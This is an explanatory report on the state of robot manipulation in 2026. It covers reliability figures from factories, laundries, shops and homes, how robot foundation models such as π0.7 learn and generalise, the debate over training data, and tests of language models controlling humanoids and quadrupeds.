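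Factory work has produced a smaller but better documented result. In November 2026, researchers from BMW and the Swiss company mimic robotics published a study of a robot that picked foam covers, which could bend when lifted, out of a bin and arranged them in a narrow row, yellow side down. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026), the robot completed the final stage of the task in 31 of 40 trials (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 88%) after two hours of guided demonstrations. The robot learned the stage quickly, but one failure in every four or five attempts would hardly be acceptable on a production line.

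The robot's policy, FLUX-mimic, was developed from a model that generates images, video and sound. *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), an account by the developer, Black Forest Labs, reports that robots running the policy have been tested and deployed at Audi. The deployment is evidence that a carmaker finds the technology promising, but it doesn't show how often the robots fail.

Laundry robots now depend less on training for one particular body. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The company says experienced teleoperators did about as well when they first tried the task on that robot. But they were controlling an unfamiliar machine, and most of them would surely have folded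 nearly every shirt with their own hands.

Progress in ordinary homes is harder to judge. Figure reports that its robots completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. 1X, which sells a home humanoid called NEO, promises only basic autonomy at delivery. Market Business News reports that owners will be able to schedule an expert to supervise NEO remotely during unfamiliar or complicated jobs. NEO could therefore be useful before it can do all the housework by itself.

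### High reliability at one job

The best evidence of sustained, reliable manipulation outside a warehouse comes from folding towels and napkins. In a 24-hour demonstration, DYNA Robotics' robot folded napkins with a 99.4% success rate. In commercial use at Monster Laundry, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, according to Rivière and Denain. The company reported a 99% quality acceptance rate.

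A 99% success rate still means about 2,000 unacceptable towels out of 200,000. A laundry may find this tolerable, because a worker can refold a towel in seconds and nobody gets hurt. The same failure rate would be alarming in a robot that carried hot soup to customers.

Towels and napkins for commercial clients are also unusually easy to fold because they are flat and nearly identical, with no sleeves or buttons. Physical Intelligence's robots fail on about one in twenty T-shirts and shorts, but on about one in four of the harder items. With an improved model, DYNA's robots also fold shirts of different fabrics and sizes, at about 40 an hour. The company has shown them folding in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall, so the skill doesn't depend on one room. However, its commercial work at Monster Laundry involved only the simple, uniform items.

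DYNA said its napkin-folding robot worked at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one about every 100 seconds, so the person in the comparison would have taken about a minute per napkin. That seems slow, unless the fold was an elaborate one for a restaurant table.

In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that robots running the same model, DYNA-1, were working in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. It also claimed that a new model, DYNA-2, had raised success rates on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. The company's own figures suggest rapid improvement, but a 90% success rate on the new tasks still means ten times as many failures as the 99% rate on towels.

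### A day in a shop

A convenience store is less predictable than a laundry. In November 2026 the Chinese company Agibot broadcast a live trial of six of its G2 humanoids staffing a Shanghai shop for 24 hours. They greeted and served customers, made coffee, heated food, cleaned and restocked shelves. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) reports that the organisers also put obstacles in the robots' way and asked them to tell ordinary cola from sugar-free.

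The robots completed 1,730 tasks. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) breaks the total down as follows:

| Task | Number completed |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering items | 369 |
| Inspecting and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greetings, which require little physical skill, make up 39% of the total. The other 1,047 tasks average about seven an hour for each robot. This rate makes the headline number less impressive, although it doesn't measure how fast the robots could work, since a shop has few customers in the middle of the night.

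Four of the robots performed adequately, and two did not. The cleaning robot came across a full trash can, left its route, went out of the shop and didn't return. The shelf robot couldn't keep up with sales. According to Qubit, it didn't work out how much stock was missing and failed to replace what had run out. The total still includes 277 shelf tasks and 128 table-cleaning tasks, so nearly a quarter of the "completed" work came from the two kinds of job in which a robot failed its shift. A robot can complete hundreds of separate tasks and still leave shelves empty, because restocking a shop also requires noticing which task to do next.

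The trial is evidence that humanoids can make coffee and fetch goods for real customers over a whole day. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because a total of completed tasks leaves out failed attempts. Qubit points out that the broadcast was mainly good publicity for Agibot, and that the company didn't publish how many people kept the robots running or what maintenance cost. If six robots needed several engineers to support them, a human shop assistant would still be cheaper and more independent.

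### A robot arm against its operator

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, comes closer to a controlled comparison between robots and people. A company called Positronic tests policies from different developers on the same robot arm. Nebius, a partner in the project, says Positronic publishes video and logs of every run so that outsiders can check the scores.

At its launch, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested each policy in hundreds of runs of one task, moving items one at a time from one bin to another. The person who set out the items didn't know which policy was controlling the robot arm. The arm had a two-fingered gripper, a wrist camera and an over-the-shoulder camera. The objects were wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The policies had trained on all four, so the test measured skill with familiar objects.

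The human baseline in this test was a person operating the same arm remotely. That makes it a fair test of the software, but a poor guide to how well people do the job with their own hands, which have more fingers and a sense of touch, and which they control directly.

In May 2026, the best of four robot policies took about seven times as long per item as the remote operator, on a measure that also penalises failures. The top two policies performed too similarly for the test to separate them. Arkhangelskiy plans to add insertion and small-part assembly, which require more precision than moving things between bins.

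Robots that learn by imitation normally move at about the speed of their demonstrations, but engineers can make them faster. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI system helps robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times faster*, describes a Georgia Tech method that ran learned tasks on physical robots at up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations. Remote operation is slow and awkward, so it is easier for a robot to work faster than a person operating it remotely than to work faster than a person using their own hands.

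A fast policy isn't necessarily more useful than a slower operator, because somebody may have to put its failures right. Arkhangelskiy builds this problem into the scoring. His measure starts with F(t), the probability that the robot has succeeded by time t. It then calculates an average time, capped at 240 seconds:

average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt.

An unrecoverable failure, such as a battery that falls out of reach, counts as the full 240 seconds. A robot that always takes 20 seconds scores 20. One that takes 10 seconds but fails unrecoverably one time in ten scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 240 = 33 seconds, so it ranks below the slower robot. The choice of 240 seconds is a judgement about how much failures matter. A factory with somebody standing next to the robot might choose a smaller number, which could reverse the ranking.

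### Running, lifting and endurance

In running, the fastest robots have clearly passed people. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final in 8.64 seconds, after a similar robot had run 8.86 in a semi-final. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. A year earlier, Tiangong Ultra had won in 21.50 seconds. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) also gives the winning times over longer distances:

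| Distance | Winning robot | Men's world record | Robot's advantage in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11% |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 13% |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s | 45% |

The robots' advantage grows with distance because people slow down much more. The human record holders averaged 10.4 metres per second over 100 metres and 7.3 over 1,500, while the winning robots averaged 11.6 and 10.6. Honor's Lightning robot ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds earlier in 2026, also faster than the men's world record pace, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Physics World reports that the race's rules had become stricter since 2025, and now favour robots that run without remote control and penalise those that leave the course for a new battery.

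That penalty suggests a limit on robot endurance. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. A robot arm plugged into the wall can fold napkins all day and night, longer than any person could. But a robot that carries its own power may need a new battery well before a person finishes an eight-hour shift.

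Robots are also better than people at lifting. Amazon's Proteus robots move loads of up to 400 kilograms around warehouses. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Conventional industrial robots weld the same joint on one car frame after another. Market Business News, citing the International Federation of Robotics, reports that five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Most of these follow a fixed script, so their strength and consistency are little evidence that robots can handle unfamiliar work.

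Running records are weak evidence about manipulation for a similar reason. A sprinting robot repeats one cycle of movement on a flat track and can correct a slightly bad step with the next one. It doesn't have to recognise an object, decide where to hold it or adjust its grip. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that professional robot builders consider sprinting the easy part.

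Engineers can also design a robot's body for the race. Before the games, Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres, to 1.05 metres. This may well have helped it run faster, but it wouldn't help with a task like buttoning a shirt. The race also didn't test whether the robots could stop safely, as human runners can. In their opening heat, both Tiangong Ultra and Lightning crashed into a thick mat after the finish. Tiangong stumbled into the crowd, and Lightning was carried off on a stretcher. The winner of the final also failed to stop and hit a padded wall at full speed.

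## How robots learn and how far their skills carry over

The robots that fold towels and sort parcels learned much of their skill from examples, and how well they would handle an unfamiliar job depends largely on what those examples contained. Many developers now start with a robot foundation model, a policy trained on broad data from many tasks or robots. They then adapt it to a particular task or robot, usually by fine-tuning, or further training on data from one task.

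### From camera images to movements

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, the model that folded T-shirts on an industrial robot, is a useful example because the company published its design in detail. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7*, the model repeats a short cycle:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, photograph the scene. The model also receives a few earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart, and the current positions of the robot's joints.
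2. A person or a planning program supplies an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next step, such as "open the fridge door".
3. A network with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) encodes the images and words as long lists of numbers. Google had already trained this network on pictures and text, so it could connect the word "fridge" with the look of a fridge before it received any robot data.
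4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the encoded information to produce the next 50 movements, either as joint positions or as positions for the gripper.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements. Meanwhile the model computes a new set from fresh images, and the cycle starts again.

Most of the company's robots make 50 small movements a second, so each set of movements covers one second. The robot gets a new set every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and discards what is left of the old one. Planning several movements at once keeps the motion smooth while the computer works, and discarding the rest lets the robot react if the fridge door sticks.

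The action expert has to deal with the fact that people do the same job in different ways. Suppose half of the recorded demonstrations grasp a mug from the left and half from the right. A network that learned the average would drive the gripper straight into the middle of the mug. Physical Intelligence avoids this with a method called flow matching. In its simplest form, engineers take a recorded sequence of movements a and some random noise ε, and mix them:

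x = (1 − τ)ε + τa, with τ between 0 and 1.

They train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, a − ε, from only the mixture x, the value of τ and the encoded scene. At run time the network starts from pure noise and moves it in the predicted direction in small steps (five for π0.7). One sample of noise may become a grasp from the left and another a grasp from the right, but both are usable.

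Verbal instructions often leave out details the robot needs, such as where to grip a door handle. For some tasks, π0.7 therefore uses a separate image generator, which produces a picture of how each camera's view should look a few seconds later if all goes well.

### Demonstrations, practice, simulation and video

Most of this training is imitation. A person teleoperates a robot through a task, and the engineers adjust the policy until it makes the recorded movements likely. In symbols, they look for the parameters θ that maximise the average of

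log π_θ(a | o, C),

where a stands for the recorded movements, o for what the robot observed just before them, and C for the instruction and any other context.

Imitation is simple, but small errors can build up. If the gripper closes slightly off centre, the towel hangs at an angle that no demonstrator produced, and the policy has no good example to follow. In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long has four times as many. Demonstrations of recovering from mistakes help, because they include examples of what to do in bad situations.

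Physical Intelligence also trains π0.7 on failures. Staff label the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. During training, π0.7 receives these labels along with the instruction, so it learns what both sloppy and neat folds look like. When the robot is working, the engineers always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trying the task instead of copying demonstrations. A person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. The robot can become better than its demonstrators this way, but it needs many attempts, and someone has to reset the task between them, for example by refilling the coffee machine. Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate specialist policies for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, then added recordings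 of the specialists' work to the training data for π0.7, its general model. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates and was faster at laundry and boxes.

Practice costs less in a simulator because falls don't damage the robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that the company trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and by reinforcement learning in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The Decoder reports that the training used over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Even at normal speed, they would together provide about 23 years of practice every hour. The method suits walking better than handling a wet glass or a shirt, because simulators only approximate friction and the way cloth bends.

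Some developers instead start by training a network to predict what will happen next in ordinary video, which requires no robot. They then teach it which movements would produce the predicted scene. FLUX-mimic, the policy that arranged foam covers for BMW, is one example. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 also trained much faster when it received pictures of the near future, because it then only had to work out the movement connecting two images. However, a predicted picture can look right even when the gripper can't reach the position in it, and pictures don't show how much force a lid requires.

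### New objects

People expect a skill to carry over to new objects, places and tasks, and even to new tools used in place of their hands. A robot may manage one of these changes and fail at the others, so Epoch AI considers how well skills transfer, along with reliability and speed, when it rates robots. Developers call a test zero-shot if the system had no specific training for the object, place or task, but the term means little unless they specify which of these was new.

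In 2025, Figure claimed in *Helix* that its robots could pick up thousands of household objects they had never encountered. The most striking recent examples involve changing how an object is used. The robotics company Generalist trained its GEN-1.5 model on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. According to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a robot given a banana swept with it. Given a dustpan, the robot instead lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing that closely resembled this.

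The dustpan is good evidence that the model can do more than replay a recording, but Generalist gives no success rate for it. Robots in commercial use are often less flexible. Galbot, a Chinese company whose robots fetch goods in shops, retrains its system for each new item, whereas a shop assistant can pick up a bottle of cough syrup without having seen the brand before.

### New places

Figure ran the largest recent test in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it took humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had them do three chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama en* (2026) describes the rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

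| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

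There was no partial credit, and a run failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure collected no data in the homes, used one fixed version of the policy for each chore, and checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding appeared in its fine-tuning data. The graders didn't know which policy they were watching. These rules address most of the usual doubts about a company demonstration.

The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, but the true uncertainty is larger because there were 14 trials per home on average, and trials in the same home share its lighting and furniture. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration video, according to *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese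 technology outlet 智东西.

"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new to the robots. Figure had already fine-tuned them on all three chores in other places, so the test doesn't show that they could do a chore they hadn't been trained on, such as ironing.

Figure also tested how much pretraining contributed. Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Figure trained a second policy with the same architecture and the same data on the three chores, but from random starting values. That policy succeeded in about 9% of trials (Леви gives 8.3%).

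This sixfold difference may come from a much smaller difference in how reliably each policy handles a single toy. If the average success rates applied to tidying living rooms, and each of the 14 or so toys were an independent step, the pretrained policy would need to succeed with about 96% of toys to clear the whole room 56% of the time. The other policy would need about 84% to clear it 9% of the time. An owner who wanted the whole room tidied would still notice a large difference.

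The comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot in a new home, but weaker evidence that they are the best data to start training with. Helix 02 (Figure's previous model) and π0.7 both started from networks already trained on images and text, but the comparison policy did not. Testing Index against a policy pretrained that way would be more informative.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these numbers come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. Even if they are accurate, the robot leaves more than four in ten chores unfinished. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

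Experience in many places seems to matter more than experience with one robot. When Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model, π0.5, in unfamiliar conditions, the robot went for the right object 94% of the time. A version trained without data from robots in many other environments did so only 33% of the time. Choosing the right object is easier than finishing the job, but the drop is very large for a change in the training data alone.

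### New tasks

A new task is harder to define than a new home. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on short jobs for which Physical Intelligence hadn't set out to collect robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. The model often succeeded without further training. It did worse on longer jobs. In Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the job.

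The robot did much better when a person talked it through the task one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used the person's instructions to train a planning program, which let the robot do the job without coaching. Teaching a robot this way takes little effort because nobody has to guide its arms, and it resembles the way one person might teach another. The result also shows that a task can require two separate abilities, since the robot could already make most of the movements but couldn't work out their order.

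Even so, the air fryer wasn't entirely new to the model. After a long search, the company found two recordings in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket shut, along with related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to say which tasks are really unseen in such a large collection. They suggest that this kind of generalisation is essentially the recombining of familiar pieces. This is reasonable, since people also cook new dishes with old skills, but it weakens the claim that a task was "never seen in training".

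They also report that success rates are often above 90% on tasks from the training data, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. So a robot that fails less than one time in ten at a familiar job may fail two to four times in ten at an unfamiliar one.

Generalist has tried to reduce the teaching a new task requires. Its previous model, GEN-1, needed about an hour of robot data per task and reached a 99% success rate on certain tasks, compared with 64% for the model before it, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). GEN-1.5 can start from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. A person performs the task with handheld grippers, an engineer places the recording in the model's 30-second memory, and the robot tries the task immediately. Across ten tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded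 59% of the time on average.

Training doesn't change the model's parameters in this mode, so, as eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out, the model hasn't learned anything lasting. It will need the demonstration again tomorrow. In another mode, Generalist fine-tunes the model on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, in ten rounds of adjustment. This raises the average success rate to 83%, although the parameters change by less than 0.15%. The company concludes that the fine-tuning reminds the model of something it "nearly knows".

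This is the closest any of these systems comes to learning a task with as little practice as a person needs. However, the tasks last only seconds, and a person who had watched someone unzip a pencil case would be unlikely to fail four times in ten. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the announcement included no independent validation.

Ten tasks are also a small sample of what hands can do. X Square, a Chinese robot company, reports a score of 55.1% for its WALL-OSS-1.0 model over 312 tasks chosen by evaluators. A list that long is harder to prepare for and less likely to favor the model by chance. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, though, because making a whole bed and opening one zipper each count as one task.

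### New robot bodies

A policy trained on one robot may not work on another with a longer arm, because the same joint movements put that arm in a different place. A person, by contrast, adjusts to borrowed garden shears within a few cuts.

Physical Intelligence collected its laundry demonstrations mainly on a small, light robot with two arms. It then ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, nearly matching ten experienced teleoperators. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots and succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first try with these arms. The teleoperators did slightly better on partial progress, at 90.9% against 85.6%.

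The way the robot folded is more informative than the near tie, because a policy that copied recorded joint angles couldn't have done it. People operating the small robot usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits their position better. The same is true of how it put a shirt in a bag in another test. The small robot's operators had held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other, while a single UR5e arm, which is taller, dropped the shirt in from above.

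π0.7 had already trained on recordings of the large arms doing other jobs, such as putting a bag in a backpack. Only the combination of these arms with folding was new. The result therefore supports the transfer of a skill between bodies in the training data, but it is little evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar body, such as a robot with five fingers and no wrist camera.

### When testers alter a familiar test

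A robot can score high on a fixed test by understanding the scene or by memorising the right movements for it. The simplest way to tell which is to change the scene. If the robot uses its cameras to find a bowl, it should reach for the new position when someone moves the bowl.

In 2025, researchers altered LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks. Their version, LIBERO-PRO, changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Leading models that had scored above 90% on the original test scored as low as 0% on the altered one. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and some made the same movements even when the instruction was gibberish.

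These failures strongly suggest that the models memorised movements. In the original test, the objects start in nearly the same places as in the demonstrations, so a model can score well while largely ignoring the instructions and the bowl's exact position. A score of 90% on that test is therefore very little evidence of general skill. The failures don't prove that every robot model relies on memorisation, because developers normally fine-tune their models on LIBERO's own narrow demonstrations before the test, and narrow training encourages memorisation.

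Physical Intelligence looked for the same weakness in physical robots. Its training data included many recordings of robots clearing tables by putting trash in a bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told the robots to put the dishes in the bin and the trash in the tub instead. Earlier models struggled with this instruction, and π0.7 followed it much better. They also asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only recorded robots moving it from the fridge to the microwave. Generated pictures of the goal were critical to success on this task.

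So broader training can weaken a habit, at least in the cases the company chose to test. An outside group could test harder cases. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots, which should make such tests easier.

### The dispute over data

Even if broad data makes skills carry over, robots may not be able to get enough of it. Physical Intelligence attributes much of Moravec's paradox to a shortage of such data, since the web holds plenty of text but few records of movement. In 2025 the journal Science Robotics published a debate about whether data will solve robotics, and Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the same journal that robots face a "100,000-year data gap".

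Goldberg's figure is the time a person would need to read everything that a large language model trains on. The calculation goes roughly like this. Fifteen trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) make about 11 trillion words. At 240 words a minute, with no breaks for sleep,

11 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 46 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years.

Teleoperation produces one hour of data for each hour an operator works, so even a thousand operators working around the clock would need a century to record as much.

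The 100,000-year figure illustrates the difference in scale, but it doesn't measure how much data a robot needs. An hour of video contains far more raw information than the 14,000 words someone can read in an hour, although much of it is repetitive. People also become skilled with their hands after far less experience. A twenty-year-old has been awake for only about 13 years, so not every learner needs 100,000. But language models need vastly more text than a child hears, and robot models built by similar methods may use data just as inefficiently.

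Several companies are trying to fill the gap with recordings of people. Generalist has workers wear "data hands", pincers that record finger movements and video, so it doesn't pay for robot time. AI Directory reports that the company has collected more than half a million hours this way, which is about 57 years, or less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. Figure's Index is growing faster. Леви reports that people using a phone app and wearable cameras add about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 48 years, or less than five if the rate rose tenfold.

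The main disagreement is over whether those hours should count. Goldberg objects that precise three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from flat video, and Rodney Brooks argues that video leaves out touch. Figure replies that a humanoid sees and moves enough like a person for the knowledge to transfer. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to find its way around rooms from human video alone. Walking to a fridge is the easy case because it requires no grip. The Helix 2.5 comparison is stronger support because it involved bedding and towels, and the two policies differed only in their pretraining.

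Goldberg expects the gap to close in another way. He wants engineers to use conventional methods, such as explicit models of geometry and motion, to make robots good enough for customers to buy. The robots would then collect data while they worked, as warehouse robots already do. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, as Figure and Generalist have in theirs.

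Measurements of how performance improves with data could help settle the matter. In language models, error tends to fall along a curve of the form

error ≈ A × D^(−α),

where D is the amount of data and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent α makes an enormous difference. If it is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data, which a company might collect in a year. If it is 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much.

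Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that Generalist presented GEN-0, the first model in its series, as a proof of concept for such scaling laws in robotics. The company says GEN-1.5's error at predicting the next movement was still falling after eight months of training. But it also changed the model's design and training methods during those months, so the improvement can't be credited to more data alone. Predicting movements accurately also doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish a chore, because one bad movement can knock over a glass. Figure says it has found a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids, too. The claim would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced the curve and it predicted success in untested homes.

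Experiments by Ai and colleagues suggest that hours of data are a poor measure for either side of the argument to use. They trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry demonstrations, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings if the data had labels for speed and quality, but without the labels, more data could make the robot worse. In another experiment, removing the most varied 20% of the data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random 20%.

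If variety matters this much, the thousandth hour of towel folding adds little, and robots may need far fewer than 100,000 years of recordings. But the rare situations that would add variety are the hardest to record, because nobody can plan when something like a kitchen accident will happen.

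## Whether general intelligence and robot skill go together

Language models have no comparable shortage of text, and they have become very good at abstract problems. One test of this, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experimenting. The best model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's default software and 99.9% with software that lets the model reuse its earlier work, as the programmer Simon Willison reports. It also developed a compact algebraic notation for the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, calls Astra the best model the foundation has tested and a major advance in how efficiently models learn to handle new environments.

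A person who could do all that could also load a dishwasher, so it is natural to expect the same of a language model controlling a robot. People also make the opposite inference, treating a robot's success in a laboratory as a step towards general intelligence. Researchers have tested the expectation about language models by putting them in charge of robots.

### Nine language models and a humanoid

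Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the simulated test in which nine leading models steered a humanoid through a warehouse but got no laundry into a washing machine. The virtual robot, a Unitree G1, has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The company released the test, AA-Robotics-Sim, in November, a month after AA-Robotics, a similar test with physical robot arms.

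The models wrote and ran code that directed the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene, and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then had ten scored episodes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, each starting from a fresh copy of those files. Merely noting where the table stood during practice would therefore have helped very little.

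Three tasks required the model to work out what to do and then do it: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and finding a checkmate in one move and playing it on the board. Three others involved putting a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher rack and a chair's worth of laundry in a washing machine. The robot also had to fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water some plants, and walk to a goal. The standards were specific; in the coffee task, for example, at least 150 millilitres had to go through the dripper, with no more than 5% spilled.

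A complete success scored 100 and partial progress earned partial credit. Laurente-Ticong lists the average scores:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra must have averaged about a quarter of the marks in its other 39 episodes.

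Success varied widely by task. Every model passed every walking episode without moving the packages in its way, and GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every piano, abacus and cart episode. These four tasks accounted for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. In the dishwasher task, which required moving one dish from a table to the rack, the nine models together placed five dishes in 90 episodes.

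The robots had persistent trouble grasping objects, which may explain some of the differences between tasks. Whenever a robot got a box onto the shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms, without closing its fingers around it. That method is harder to use on a dinner plate, while piano keys and abacus beads don't need a grip at all. The cart task fits this explanation less well, because the robot had to seat a part fully and let go of it, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so ten times out of ten.

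The simulator may have caused some of the failures, because an error in simulated friction would affect a slippery plate more than a piano key. But most adults could put one dish in a rack on every attempt, even with an awkward tool, which is far better than five successes in 90.

A second test in simulation, Robots' Last Exam, came out three days later. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, from the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, describes how nine models had to complete 16 whole jobs, such as preparing a drink. In one version, they controlled free-floating grippers and a camera they could put anywhere. Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other, they controlled a robot with a body, two arms and realistic limits on its movements, and no model completed any job.

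The steps for making a drink are much the same in both versions, so the drop suggests that the models had trouble controlling the body. An arm can reach only some positions, and it can knock things over on the way. But even with floating grippers, the best model failed at 11 of the 16 jobs, so controlling the body was only part of the difficulty. Fable 5.2 did better on separate actions that started from a prepared scene, succeeding 46 times out of 80. At that rate, two independent actions in a row would succeed about one time in three, and five in a row about one time in sixteen.

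### From steering to programming

In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser sensor just by choosing commands such as "rotate" or "go to these coordinates". Jacobs, in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, describes how they tried to help in an office, for example by finding the package that contained butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people giving the same commands completed 95%. One model turned on the spot several times and got nowhere. Physical clumsiness can't explain these results, because the robot had no hands and couldn't fall over.

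So in 2025 the models were poor even at the part of robot control that looks most like thinking. The perfect walking scores in AA-Robotics-Sim suggest that they have since improved a lot at it, though a simulated warehouse may be easier than searching an office for hidden butter.

Language models are far better at programming a robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly split eight employees with little robotics experience into two teams and gave them eight tasks involving a four-legged robot and a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven tasks, and the other completed six. On tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

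In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Both human teams had finished four of the tasks, including connecting to the robot's camera and writing a program to steer it. The team without Claude took 361 minutes on those four, and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It also wrote a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, whose members had explored many side projects.

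Opus 4.7 then failed to make the robot fetch the ball. The robot could get behind the ball and knock it, but not with enough control to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting off course and adjust the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

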